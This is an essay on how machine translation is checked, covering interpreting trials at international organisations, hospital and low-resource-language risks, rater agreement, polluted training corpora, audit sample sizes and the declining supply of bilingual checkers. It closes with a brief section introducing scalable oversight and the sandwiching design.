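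Trump has said that a leader with a bad interpreter comes away thinking the conversation went well, according to Mail.ru's *Трамп отметил важность работы переводчиков в контактах с коллегами*, a Russian news item. He had also noticed an interpreter translate one of his long remarks at about a quarter of its length. Length is among the few things a listener can judge in an unknown language, but a short translation is only weak evidence of a bad one, since a good interpreter may cut repetition.

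### Machine interpreting in international meetings

No foreign ministry seems to have announced that it uses machine interpreting in negotiations. France's 13,000 diplomatic staff have had a tool called DiploIA for translation and transcription since May 2025, according to Slator's *French Government Quietly Deploys a Language AI Tool for 13K Diplomats*. The South Korean foreign ministry's *Ministry of Foreign Affairs Holds Kick-off Meeting for Phase 2* (2026) describes pilot AI services for its diplomats but does not mention interpreting.

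International organisations have tested machine interpretation, mostly to save money. The World Health Organization's interpreters took 18 speeches from the 2024 World Health Assembly, three in each of its six official languages, and had a product called Wordly interpret each into the other five. Graders marked the 90 results sentence by sentence, with a pass mark of 75%. According to WHO's *Report on WORDLY AI Interpretation* (2025), one passed, from English into French, and the average score was 46%. Each of the 90 contained at least one error that could embarrass the organisation or a speaker.

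An Arabic speaker said that maternal mortality had fallen "by about 70%". The system translated this into both French and Russian as "to about 70%", less than half the improvement the speaker reported. French and Russian delegates could not have caught the error by comparing notes, because both versions contained it. In the Arabic version of Spain's statement, a reference to Hamas became the meaningless "Ifer", and the written transcript replaced it with the United States. The system also lagged up to 32 seconds behind the speaker, compared with about 5 for a human interpreter, and sometimes never translated the last sentences.

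The test was severe because the graders belonged mainly to the language service that the software might replace, chose speeches for their difficulty, and did not grade human interpreters on the same speeches. Where no grader knew both languages, they worked from an English translation that they could not check themselves. The software is also more than a year old. Even so, it confused Hamas with the United States, and a system that makes such errors is not close to being usable in talks.

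WHO allows AI interpreting only in internal staff meetings. It recommends including people who understand the languages, and recording the meeting so that WHO's interpreters can assess the output.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, started out more favorable to AI interpretation but reached a similar position. In informal trials, delegates found the output acceptable for general information in most languages, but not in Arabic. ITU's *Report on the challenges and opportunities of the use of AI-powered interpretation* (2025) puts the cost at about $150 to $300 an hour for all language combinations and judges the quality insufficient for negotiations. None of the suppliers ITU contacted could provide an objective evaluation of its own accuracy. Someone also had to follow the discussion and tell the system which language was coming next.

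As safeguards, ITU tells participants that they are listening to software, uses it only in low-sensitivity meetings because the speech goes to outside servers, and has its own language staff assess 15 minutes of each test. ITU's *Summary Record of the Seventeenth Meeting* (2026) reports that delegates at a January 2026 meeting had noticed improvement but still thought the quality too low for formal or technical sessions, and that the secretariat agreed. ITU is less careful with text. It machine-translates nearly 5,000 web pages and normally checks none before publication, and delegates had found important errors in Chinese text and in Russian abbreviations.

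Pressure to use the software is growing. In September 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution that encourages the Secretary-General to use machine translation under "appropriate human oversight" and notes that the UN's cash shortage is hurting its work in several languages. This account of the resolution comes from Andorra's representative, as recorded in the United Nations' *General Assembly*, a speech-recognition transcript that the UN marks as not an official record.

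### Why patients and claimants cannot copy it

Paired interpreting works because both governments can pay for an interpreter, and either can refuse to talk without one. A patient in an emergency department or an applicant in an asylum interview can usually do neither. Even if the hospital hires a careful interpreter, there is no second interpreter in the room to notice a mistake.

In American civil cases, a party can hire a "check interpreter", who listens to the official interpreter and objects to mistakes. A check interpreter serves the same purpose as a diplomat's own interpreter and costs less, but most people who need one still cannot afford it.

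A bilingual friend can do part of the job for free, by listening while the hospital's interpreter talks and speaking up if something is wrong. The patient, not the hospital, should choose the friend, for the same reason that a government chooses its own interpreter.

A patient with no such friend can run an app on her own phone while the hospital's interpreter speaks. If the two differ, she can't tell which is right, but she can ask the doctor to repeat the point. If the hospital is also using an app, the two programs may make the same mistake, and then their translations won't differ.

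## Languages with poor machine translation and few checkers

A patient can compare an interpreter with an app only if a usable app exists for her language, and she can bring a bilingual friend only if enough of its speakers also know English. Researchers call a language low-resource if little digital text exists for training or testing translation systems. These languages tend to have the worst translation software and the fewest people who could correct its output.

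Jue, an emergency doctor at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, ran a small exercise with the hospital's interpreters (Jue 2026). They were given phrases that Google Translate and language models had translated from English, and had to work out the meaning without seeing the original. Both ChatGPT and Google Translate had produced nonsensical phrases and made-up words in Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali, three languages of the Horn of Africa.

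The interpreters could not see the English, which put them in the patient's position. Someone who already knows that the original was "change the bandage daily" may find that meaning in a translation that would baffle anyone else. Jue gives no counts, so a hospital can't use the exercise to estimate how often such errors occur.

A patient may notice an invented Amharic word, but to the doctor who hands it over it looks like any other.

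### Why the two shortages come together

Translation software learns a language from text, and most of the world's 7,000 languages have little of it online. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that covers more than 1,600 languages. The system has at least some ability to translate from 1,600 languages and into about 1,200. The paper estimates that it raises the number of languages that models understand sufficiently well from about 200 to more than 400.

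Models translate many languages into English better than they translate English into those languages. Similarities between related languages help a model interpret an unfamiliar text, which it can then translate into good English. In the other direction, it has to produce the unfamiliar words and grammar itself. *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (Nyalang and Debbarma, 2026) describes a system for an official language of the Indian state of Tripura, which has about 1.5 million speakers. On a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation, the system scored 38.6 into English and 15.3 into Kokborok. Scores for different target languages are not strictly comparable, but the gap fits this pattern. A doctor who sees good English on the screen may wrongly assume that the patient sees equally good Kokborok.

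Checkers are scarce partly because people may speak a language at home but seldom write it. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), on speech recognition in more than 1,600 languages, notes that some native speakers are less comfortable with the written form, and that spelling often varies. Lombard, a language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland, has about 3.5 million speakers and no agreed spelling. A relative who interprets well in conversation may therefore be unable to check the translation of a printed leaflet.

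Test sets are missing for the same reason. In *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*, Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) count fewer than 30 languages with comprehensive tests that don't rely on machine translation. They point out that the communities most in need of such tests are the least likely to have the money and experts to make them.

A language with more speakers does not always have better machine translation. Icelandic has fewer than half a million speakers, but it has a state, universities and a place in the main annual translation contest. Oshiwambo, a group of related languages in Namibia and Angola, has over a million speakers, but Google Translate, DeepL and Microsoft Translator offer none of its varieties.

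Machine translation can be good even for a low-resource language. In *HealMed* (2026), experts rated machine translations of medical test material in eight languages, including Swahili. The average was above 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy, fluency and completeness, although Swahili scored lowest on all three. A different group of experts judged each language, so the ranking is only rough.

### Measuring quality with three raters

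Nyalang and Debbarma had three people rate their system's Kokborok translations of 50 everyday English sentences. One was an expert in the structure of the language, one a native speaker who researches it, and one a native speaker without training. Each worked separately and scored adequacy and fluency from 1 to 5.

To test whether two raters agree on individual sentences, researchers often use Cohen's kappa:

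κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of sentences that both raters scored the same, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If two raters agree on 60% of sentences and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.2. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Rater | Average adequacy | Kappa with the expert | Kappa with the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic expert | 3.76 | | 0.67 |
| Native researcher | 3.84 | 0.67 | |
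| Untrained native speaker | 3.64 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

The three averages are close, but the untrained speaker agreed with the researcher on individual sentences no more than chance would predict. An average can therefore look reliable even when the ratings of individual sentences depend on who reads them.

Nyalang and Debbarma attribute the low agreement to untrained people using rating scales differently. That is plausible, since the usual form of kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5. But the trained raters may also share an academic idea of good Kokborok that ordinary readers don't have. With only one untrained rater, nobody can tell which explanation is right. Adding a few more ordinary speakers would help more than adding another linguist, and asking them to explain a text's instructions would avoid the rating scale.

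Fifty sentences are also too few to rule out dangerous errors. If a system makes a critical error in 6% of sentences, the chance of finding none in 50 is 0.94⁵⁰, or about 5%. A clean result is therefore reasonable evidence that the rate is below 6%, but little evidence that it is below 2%.

*The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (Küpers, 2026) describes a planned test for Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, the two varieties of Oshiwambo with a standard written form. Two independent translators will translate 600 English items into both varieties. Both will translate the same 30 items, and the project will publish the two versions without declaring either correct. If two fluent translators differ a lot, a machine that differs from one of them may still be right.

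The translators will not see a machine draft, so it should not influence them. In *Global PIQA* (2025), native speakers were asked to correct machine-translated test questions in over 100 languages, and some at first changed the source text to match the translation. A hospital reviewer who did the same would be changing the doctor's instructions.

About 30% of the English items are based on questions that people sent to a Namibian WhatsApp assistant, so the test should resemble real use. It also has at least 30 items for each of 11 known difficulties, such as negation, but only about nine per difficulty are in the part reserved for the headline score. A system that gets one negation in ten wrong would get all nine right 39% of the time (0.9⁹), but would get all 30 right only 4% of the time. Küpers accepts that readers should be cautious about scores for single difficulties.

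A larger project also needs to check that its raters understand the source. For *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages*, Ahsan, Mujadia and colleagues (2025) collected over a million ratings for 13 languages. They assumed that raters knew their native language but tested their English or Hindi with ten reading questions. Six correct answers were enough to pass, which is a low standard for someone who has to notice a missing condition in a health text.

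### Why automatic scores are least reliable here

Few human ratings exist in these languages for training programs that score translations. The largest collection that Ahsan and colleagues know of has about 1.29 million ratings but covers only 41 language directions. For a language outside that set, a program has to extrapolate from the languages it was trained on.

Nyalang and Debbarma had Google's Gemini translate 25,000 English sentences into Kokborok for about $7. They planned to discard bad translations using a program that measures similarity of meaning, but it failed because it had not been trained on Kokborok. A cut-off of 0.3 would have discarded more than half of the translations. When they inspected samples, they found acceptable translations with scores between 0.04 and 0.15, so they kept almost all of the translations as training text.

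The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Alastruey and colleagues warn that many systems covering over 1,000 languages can produce text that looks fluent but is unintelligible or unrelated to the target language. They used the Bible, which exists in many languages, to test translation into more than 1,500 of them, but a good score on Bible text is weak evidence that a system can translate a hospital discharge sheet accurately.

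A language model used as an auditor can also give a misleadingly high figure. *Translate-R1* (2026) reported "98.4% fidelity" for the low-resource languages after Claude Opus reviewed 2,289 test items. The model was asked to check that each item was in the right language, was related to the English and had a plausible answer in the right format, but not whether the translation was accurate.

Testing on problems translated by people can show when a machine-translated test is misleading. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes models trained to solve maths problems in Greek and tested on problems translated by a model from the same family as the one that wrote their training examples. When the test included the machine-translated problems, one trained model appeared to beat the original by 0.6 percentage points. On 250 problems that people had translated, the original led by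 1.1 points. The trained models had apparently become used to the translating model's style of Greek. In a language with nobody to translate 250 problems, researchers would have published the wrong result without knowing it.

Issaka and colleagues propose using translation scores as an inexpensive first estimate of a model's other abilities in a language. For one model, the median correlation between translation scores and scores on other tests was 0.91 with one scoring program. They could calculate the correlation only for languages that already had those other tests, so it may not hold for languages without them.

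### Wikipedia editions that few of their writers could read

Anyone can add to any language edition of Wikipedia, including people who don't know the language. In September 2025, the committee that oversees Wikipedia's languages agreed to close the edition in Greenlandic, which has roughly 60,000 speakers. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* reproduces the decision. In two decades, only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed to the edition. Most articles were short or unintelligible, and machine translators had often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language.

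The edition's only active administrator, an academic expert in Greenlandic, had to find and delete such text. Most of the people who added it presumably couldn't read it. Errors that would attract complaints within hours on a busy site could stay up because hardly anyone who could recognize them visited. The committee decided to move any remaining content to an incubator, where speakers could revive the edition later.

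Machine-made articles are also common in larger languages. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) audited selected articles and flagged 44 of 106 in Swahili (41.5%) as made by bots or Wikipedia's translation tool, compared with 7% or less in most European editions. Some of the flagged articles may be good, because a Swahili speaker can correct the tool's draft. The audit identified bots only by their usernames.

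Such pages also end up in the collections of web text that developers use for training. For *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (Signoroni and Rychlý, 2026), a native speaker examined samples of the text available for Lombard. In one collection, 93% of the sample was repetitive filler, almost all of it from bot-written Wikipedia entries on towns and transport stops. Another supposedly contained 8.7 million pairs of matching Lombard and English sentences, but 99 of the 100 sampled were unusable. If the sample is representative, the collection has about 87,000 good pairs, and finding them would require software or people able to recognise good Lombard.

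Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *MameLoshnLM*, did a similar audit of mC4, a widely used collection of web text in 101 languages. They looked for sites that published automatic versions in many languages at once, ran a second language-identification program and inspected hundreds of sites by hand. This is what they found among the pages labelled Yiddish:

| Actual content | Pages | Share |
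|---|---|---|
| Text from known Yiddish sources | 60,587 | 42.2% |
| Machine translation | 42,765 | 29.8% |
| Hebrew, which uses the same alphabet | 31,485 | 21.9% |
| Fragments, mixed pages and small sources | 8,871 | 6.2% |

Forty thousand machine-translated pages make up nearly a third of the Yiddish part of the collection, but would be a tiny share of the billions of pages in English. Developers seldom discover such problems, because an audit needs people who can read the language. For *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a newer collection, speakers inspected samples in only 23 languages, and the number of documents they checked depended on who was available. They found that the Bosnian part was mostly Serbian.

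### Better text and better-paid checkers

Katz and colleagues also tried replacing the bad text, training an open model on more than 900 million words of Yiddish, most of them from digitised books. The model outperformed open models of similar size and wrote more natural Yiddish, with fewer Germanised forms. Yiddish has a century of printed books and an institution that scanned them, which many spoken languages lack. People have to write new material for those languages. Meta's project commissioned text for 108 very low-resource languages.

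Paying translators to correct machine output helps only if they know both languages. The Open Knowledge Association (OKA) pays people by the hour to translate Wikipedia articles with AI and review the results. OKA's founder reports in *Ten thousand translated articles* (Diff, 2026) that translators changed 27% of the AI's text in a sample of 119 articles, and that 5% to 6% of the errors altered the meaning. He concludes that nobody should publish the output unreviewed.

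According to Mynavi News' *WikipediaでAI翻訳のミス続出、5回でブロックされる新ルールとは* (2026), other Wikipedia editors found errors that OKA's reviewers had missed, and learned that OKA had not checked applicants' language skills before hiring them. Since February 2026, a paid OKA translator who has received four warnings in six months can be blocked without notice for a fifth failure. OKA translates mainly into English, where plenty of volunteers can catch mistakes, whereas Greenlandic Wikipedia had only one administrator.

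A small community could get more from its few checkers by paying them to check the texts where errors do the most harm. Harborview's method also makes good use of them. Jue recommends that staff go through discharge instructions with the patient and a telephone or video interpreter, which lets one Tigrinya interpreter serve hospitals in several cities without writing anything.

### Refusing to offer a language

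A developer could withhold a language until its translations reach a set standard. Listing a language in a menu suggests that the software works for it, so withholding the language would avoid giving users false assurance. It would also reduce the amount of bad text that reaches Wikipedia and future training data.

The main translation services don't offer Oshiwambo. Speakers can still get plausible-looking translations from chatbots, but Küpers found no published test of their quality.

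Refusing to translate also has a drawback when no interpreter is available, because people are left with the majority language. Eurac Research's *Greenland* notes that legal documents there are often in Danish, although Greenlandic is also allowed in court, and that inconsistent translation causes confusion. A Greenlander who reads little Danish may prefer a rough translation to none if it shows which paragraph concerns her.

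A standard that requires proof would also exclude good systems. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of sentences contain a critical error, reliable raters would have to check about 150 sentences and find no critical errors (0.98¹⁵⁰ is about 5%). A language with three raters could fail to qualify even if its translations were very good.

The case for refusal is strongest when an institution sends out text in the language. A wrong instruction on hospital paper carries the hospital's authority, and the institution can usually pay for a telephone interpreter instead. In Haitian Creole, for example, ChatGPT and Google Translate have both proved riskier than professional translation. The institution still has to check whoever it hires, since the unreadable aid notices in Alaska Native languages came from a translation company.

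The case for withholding translation is weaker for a person who privately translates a foreign text for its gist, or for a doctor trying to understand a patient, because software is usually better at translating into English. A service could therefore offer Oshikwanyama to English and either withhold English to Oshikwanyama or offer it with a warning that no speaker has tested it. It could also block the translation of whole websites, which would keep most of the untested text off the web.

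Speakers should help set the standard, because they live with the results. The committee closed the Greenlandic Wikipedia partly because people in Greenland seemed to dislike the project. Another community might want an imperfect tool and be willing to report its errors, if someone at the company reads the reports and can correct the system.

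## Whether a society with fewer bilinguals can still check its translations

Bad text piled up on the Greenlandic Wikipedia because hardly anyone who could recognise it was checking. Larger languages have far more people who could check a translation, but good software gives people less reason to learn a language or train as a translator. How many bilinguals a society needs depends on the kind of checking it expects them to do. An ordinary reader may happen to notice an error (chance discovery), an office may pay a translator to read one document (commissioned review), or someone may read a random sample of a system's output to judge the whole system (a sampling audit).

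### Chance discovery

In the summer of 2025 a Mexican man in Washington state called the Department of Licensing about his driving licence. He speaks English, but he pressed 2 for Spanish because the wait for an English-speaking agent was long. An AI voice answered in English with a strong Spanish accent. According to the Associated Press' *Callers to Washington state hotline press 2 for Spanish* (2026), his wife, Maya Edwards, called again months later, heard the same voice and posted a video that drew about 2 million views. The department apologised and started looking for the cause. Callers who spoke only Spanish had heard the same voice all along, but they would have had the most trouble explaining the fault to an English-speaking agent.

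Nobody has to hire or train anyone for chance discovery. It only requires that one reader sees the fault and tells somebody who can fix it. If each reader has a probability q of doing both, the chance that at least one of N readers reports the error is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

The table compares two invented values of q, the second of which would apply if half of the bilingual readers disappeared.

| Text | Readers | Chance of a report if q is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of a report if q is 1 in 2,000 |
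|---|---|---|---|
| A letter | 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| A clinic's leaflet | 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| A public notice | 10,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

Losing half the bilinguals reduces the chance of catching an error most for the leaflet. It makes little difference for the public notice, because plenty of bilinguals remain, or for the letter, because almost nobody would have caught that error anyway.

In June 2026 a local business association in Ottawa put up road signs along Bank Street advertising "Placettes Pubiques", or "pubic squares", because "publiques" was missing its "l". Gorge News Center's *Mon dieu! French signs in Ottawa not suitable for public* (2026) quotes the association's director, who called it an unintentional translation error and did not blame software. Many of the people who read the signs knew French. The signs went up early on a Saturday and were gone by Sunday morning,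 according to the Greek news site Enikos.

A badly translated Japanese sign at Gimpo Airport in Seoul lasted much longer. The South Korean news site iNews24 reported in June 2026 that Japanese travellers joked that the sign was one of the airport's attractions, and that its replacement was wrong too. Many people noticed the mistake, but sharing a photo of a funny sign with friends does not alert the airport.

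Senders sometimes notice errors in translations of their own messages. Japan's trade minister, Ryosei Akazawa, complained in autumn 2026 that X had put a wrong name into the automatic English versions of his posts three times, according to UA.News' *Trade Minister Akazawa Blames X for Translation Errors*. One translation replaced the name of Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, with that of Sheikh Hasina, a predecessor who has lived in exile since 2024. Names are among the easiest things to check in a foreign language, so a decline in bilinguals would hinder the discovery of these errors less than it would hinder the discovery of most others.

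### Commissioned review

Commissioned review needs one qualified reader per document, or two for a two-step review, so the work grows with the volume of text. Machine translation has increased that volume enormously.

Canada's federal government trained its own translation tool, GCtranslate, on texts from its Translation Bureau. By June 2026 public servants had translated over 300 million words with it, or more than 800,000 pages, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026). In Brewster and colleagues' study, reviewers of hospital instructions took an average of 7.1 minutes for 75 words. At that pace, reviewing everything from GCtranslate would take about 470,000 hours, or a year's work for nearly 300 people at 1,600 hours each. Reviewing routine memos would go faster, but probably not fast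 enough for anyone to pay for it.

To stay financially viable, the Translation Bureau plans to lose 339 employees over five years through retirements and resignations, as Morrison (2026) reported in *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau*. A federal union opposes the cuts. The government says that translators assess the quality of GCtranslate's results, but at this volume they can only be reading a small part of them.

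Journalists reported some of the errors. 98.5 FM's *Quand la traduction automatique dérape* covers an investigation of public servants' first six months using the tool. It had translated "Buy Canadian Policy" as "Acheter une politique canadienne" (buy a Canadian policy), and "cum growth", short for cumulative growth, as "sperme croissance" (semen growth). MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) also reported many errors. These examples show that the tool makes absurd mistakes, but journalists pick the most striking ones, so a random sample would be needed to show how common errors are.

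### The arithmetic of an audit

If 1% of the documents a system translates contain a critical error, the chance that a random sample of n documents includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This chance first reaches 95% at n = 299, so an auditor who finds no critical error in 299 randomly chosen documents can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%.

The result applies only to one language and one version of the software. A government that uses 40 languages and receives four updates a year would need

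299 × 40 × 4 = 47,840 documents

At ten minutes each, that is about 8,000 hours, or a year's work for five full-time readers. Five people can't read all 40 languages between them, so the government needs at least 40 readers, each working about 200 hours a year, or five weeks. A second reader for every language would bring the number to 80.

Ten minutes is enough to check about 100 words at the hospital reviewers' pace, so longer documents would take more time. The table shows how the total changes under other assumptions.

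| Audit | Documents per language and version | Hours a year for 40 languages and four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Meet an error that occurs in 1% of documents | 299 | 8,000 |
| The same, with readers who miss a third of critical errors | 448 | 12,000 |
| Meet an error that occurs in 0.1% of documents | 2,995 | 80,000 |
| Detect a rise from 1% to 2% between two versions | about 2,300 | 62,000 |

The second row is closer to what human reviewers seem to achieve. The last row, which assumes that the auditor wants an 80% chance of showing that the new version is worse, is the most discouraging. An office would like to know whether last month's update doubled the number of dangerous letters, but a sample of 299 documents is too small to show this. If the auditor found three errors in that sample, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%.

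An audit of a sample takes far less labour than reviewing everything. For GCtranslate, a careful reader would need about 180 hours for 299 pages, compared with 470,000 hours for the whole output. The readers don't have to work for the office that sent the documents, and one audit could serve every hospital that uses the same version of the same program for similar texts. But the audit doesn't correct pages outside the sample. At a 1% rate, 800,000 pages would include 8,000 with a critical error, and the audit wouldn't help the people who received them.

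#### Large and small languages

The sample size doesn't depend on how many people speak the language or how much text the system translates into it. An auditor needs 299 documents for Spanish, which has tens of millions of readers, and the same number for Tigrinya. The cost per reader is therefore tiny for Spanish but can be high for Tigrinya.

For rare languages, an audit may not make sense. A hospital that sends out 200 Somali leaflets a year has too few for a sample of 299. It should have a translator read all 200, which takes less time than the audit and also corrects the errors.

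Whether a society can check its translations depends more on its institutions than on its number of speakers. Estonian has about a million speakers. According to the Latvian news site Press.lv, 55 people at the European Commission work on translations into Estonian and handled more than 100,000 pages last year, and several thousand people in Estonia make a living from translation. Finding one of them for five weeks of work would be easy. Kokborok, in India, has roughly as many speakers, but the European Union does not pay for translation into it.

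In a language with only a few qualified readers, the person who audits the software may also have translated the texts that the developers trained it on. She might accept its mistakes because it learned them from her translations, and the audit ends if she retires.

### How many translators there are

The United States publishes the most detailed figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* gives 73,900 jobs in 2025, 28% of them held by self-employed people. The table also includes figures from earlier editions, as reported by Slator and O*NET OnLine's *Colorado Employment Trends*.

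| Year | Interpreter and translator jobs | Official forecast at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 68,200 | 80,300 by 2026 |
| 2023 | 78,300 | |
| 2024 | 75,300 | 76,600 by 2034 |
| 2025 | 73,900 | 75,400 by 2035 |

The Bureau did not design these editions as a matched series, so small differences between them mean little. But the 2017 forecast for 2026 was clearly too high. The Bureau now expects about 6,000 openings a year, most of them to replace people who leave.

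According to the OECD, the number of language professionals in the United States almost tripled in 20 years, and better machine translation did not replace them between 2015 and 2019. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that growth almost stopped around 2010, as Google Translate became popular, and that the number has fallen markedly in the last five years. Translators' share of all US employment is almost 20% below its peak, not counting freelancers, who have probably lost more. New translation projects on the main online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT appeared.

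Two Oxford researchers, Llanos-Paredes and Frey, tried to measure how much of the slowdown is due to software by comparing 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google Translate became an app. Where people used it more, employment of translators grew less. Because such places may differ in other ways, the researchers also used an instrumental variable, a statistical method for isolating the effect of one cause, and ran placebo tests on data where the app should have made no difference. Frey estimates in *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills* that machine translation prevented about 28,000 new translator jobs from being created between 2010 and 2023, which is more than a third of the current total. The estimate does not mean that 28,000 people lost their jobs.

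Evidence from elsewhere is thinner. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a survey of 787 members of a British translators' trade organisation, in which 36% reported losing work to AI. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026) reports that China's translation workforce is still growing by 0.9% a year, to about 6.87 million people. The figures come from an industry report that a translation professor quoted at a book fair. Nearly 30% of the industry's translation jobs now go to the client without any human work.

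### How many bilinguals there are

The United States has far more bilinguals than professional interpreters and translators. In 2025, 74.2 million people, or 22.9% of those aged five and over, spoke a language other than English at home, according to USAFacts' *How many people speak a language other than English at home*. Of these, 63.1% said they spoke English "very well", which is about 46.8 million people, or some 630 for every professional. The share who speak another language at home has doubled over several decades, according to Civil Beat's *A Growing Share Of US Residents Speak A Language Other Than English* (2025).

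The number of possible checkers is smaller than these figures suggest, because the survey covers speaking but not reading. It also varies by language. Only 44.4% of Vietnamese speakers say they speak English very well, compared with 85.2% of Hindi speakers. The smallest languages are also losing speakers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *New Data on Detailed Languages Spoken at Home* (2025) counts 342,311 speakers of Native North American languages in 2017–2021, 6% fewer than eight years earlier. These speakers are spread over many languages, so some languages have very few.

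In the European Union, 59% of people said in 2023 that they could hold a conversation in a second language, according to the European Commission's *New Eurobarometer shows Europeans' positive attitude towards language learning* (2024). According to the news agency dpa, this is 3 percentage points more than in 2012, and the share is almost 80% among people aged 15 to 24. But the share of Europeans who can converse in German as a foreign language fell from 12% to 10%, so the Berlin tenant from the beginning would have slightly more trouble finding a friend to read her letter.

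Enrolment in language courses at American colleges fell by 29.3% between 2009 and 2021, according to a Modern Language Association census reported in Inside Higher Ed's *Foreign language enrollment sees steepest decline on record* (2023). The number of bachelor's degrees in languages and literature has fallen by 50.8% since 2012, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Humanities degrees hit their lowest numbers in decades*.

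These enrolment figures are a better guide to the future supply of translators, many of whom start in language classes, than to the number of bilinguals. Most Americans who speak two languages well learned one of them at home, and few students of first-year French reach the level needed to check a contract. The decline began years before language models, though Korean enrolment rose by 38.3% between 2016 and 2021. The association's director blames much of the decline on funding cuts.

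### The case that oversight weakens

Llanos-Paredes and Frey found that better machine translation reduced demand for Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German in job advertisements. If employers ask for languages less often, fewer bilinguals will be in offices where they could notice bad translations. A bank that stops hiring Spanish speakers for its call centre, for example, also loses the clerk who would have noticed that its Spanish letters were wrong. Nobody seems to have counted how many translation errors people discover by chance each year, so the claim that they are discovering fewer is an inference.

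The evidence on training consists of individual cases. Bar-Ilan University in Israel is closing its translation department, which had been enrolling about three students a year, according to Globes' *אפקט ה-AI*. The department was the only one in the country that combined a translation certificate, interpreter training and research degrees. The Middlebury Institute in Monterey, California, one of the best-known schools in the field, will end its in-person graduate programmes in 2027.

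Those who do train may not get enough practice. 虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026) describes how beginners in China used to learn on simple, badly paid jobs. Software now does most of those jobs, and clients want translators with years of experience, which beginners have no way to get. The article interviewed only four translators, but the same could plausibly happen anywhere. It would take years to show up in employment figures because today's reviewers trained before the change.

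Lower rates can leave reviewers less time to check each translation. The Financial Times interviewed translators whose agencies had them correct machine drafts instead of translating from scratch. One agency cut the rate for TV subtitles from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video, so a translator has to work more than three times as fast to earn the same. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese, said that a thorough check is "two or three times harder than pure translation work". Many experienced translators refuse such jobs, less skilled people take them, and some companies have begun to drop the human check. Press.lv reports that in Estonia the average price of a page was about €12 in 2019, and some recent tenders go below €8.

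The fall in pay is well documented. Reviewers probably miss more errors as a result, but no one has measured this because it would require testing them repeatedly over several years.

Some offices plan to remove their reviewers. Canada's weather service is looking for software to translate its alerts between English and French with no human involvement, according to Western Standard's *Federal agency eyes AI to replace human translators for weather alerts*. A bilingual team currently corrects machine drafts and stays on standby around the clock. If the service disbands the team, it loses both its review and the people best able to audit the new software.

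### The case that it need not

Most bilinguals in the United States come from migration and family life, neither of which depends on language classes or the price of translation. Heritage speakers, who grew up with a language at home, may read it less well than they speak it, but they can often tell when a school notice makes no sense. These sources of bilinguals can shrink too. New enrolments of foreign students at surveyed American colleges fell by 15% in autumn 2026, according to Higher Ed Dive's *International student enrollment fell 2.7% in 2025-26*, and some of the students who didn't enrol would have stayed in the country.

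The recipient of a translation may also be able to check it. An English speaker who sends a translated letter to Denmark doesn't need to know Danish if the reader knows English and can see the original. Eurostat reports that in ten EU countries at least 90% of working-age adults say they know a foreign language, and in most cases this presumably includes English. Attaching the source to every translation is free and lets such readers check it. This doesn't help an Amharic speaker in a hospital, who needs the translation because he can't read English.

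Automatic checkers could do most of the reading and pass only doubtful texts to people. Because these checkers can make the same mistakes as the translator, a human auditor should still check a random sample of the documents they approve. The number of human readers needed then depends on the size of the sample, not on the total volume.

*Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes technology-related employment in the language industry as fairly healthy, with a widening range of jobs for linguists who understand when to use machine translation. An auditor of translations needs the same skills. Bar-Ilan's rector, Amnon Albeck, told Globes that people may still have to check the AI's translations, but wondered whether a translator or an expert in the subject should do it. The ideal checker for a drug leaflet is a pharmacist who reads both languages, and such pharmacists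 are more likely to come from migrant families than from translation departments.

The most general reply is that societies already rely on technologies that few people inspect. A few inspectors, for example, are enough to check lift cables for all passengers. The comparison holds for sampling audits of translations, with two differences. A faulty lift stops or falls, so inspectors learn from its failures, but most bad translations go unnoticed. Lift inspectors can also move between cities, while an auditor of Somali translations can't take over the Vietnamese ones.

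For large languages, a shortage of bilinguals is a poor reason not to audit. At the American median wage of $28.93 an hour for interpreters and translators, the basic audit of 40 languages would cost about $230,000 a year in pay. Lifts are inspected because the law in many places requires it, but offices seldom have a similar duty to audit their machine-translated letters. For languages with only a few qualified readers, money alone won't produce an auditor by next year, because someone first has to learn to read both languages well.

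## Translation as a test of how non-experts can oversee AI

A government with nobody to check its Somali translations can train someone, even if it takes years. AI safety researchers are preparing for a harder case, in which AI systems do work that nobody can learn to judge in time. They use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let people supervise AI on work they could not judge unaided. These methods are hard to test, because if nobody can judge the work, nobody can tell whether the supervision succeeded.

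### The sandwiching design

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) proposed a way to use existing models to test how non-experts can oversee AI. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than some people but worse than experts. The people the model outperforms try to get reliable work out of it without the experts' help, and the experts then grade the result. Cotra called this "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

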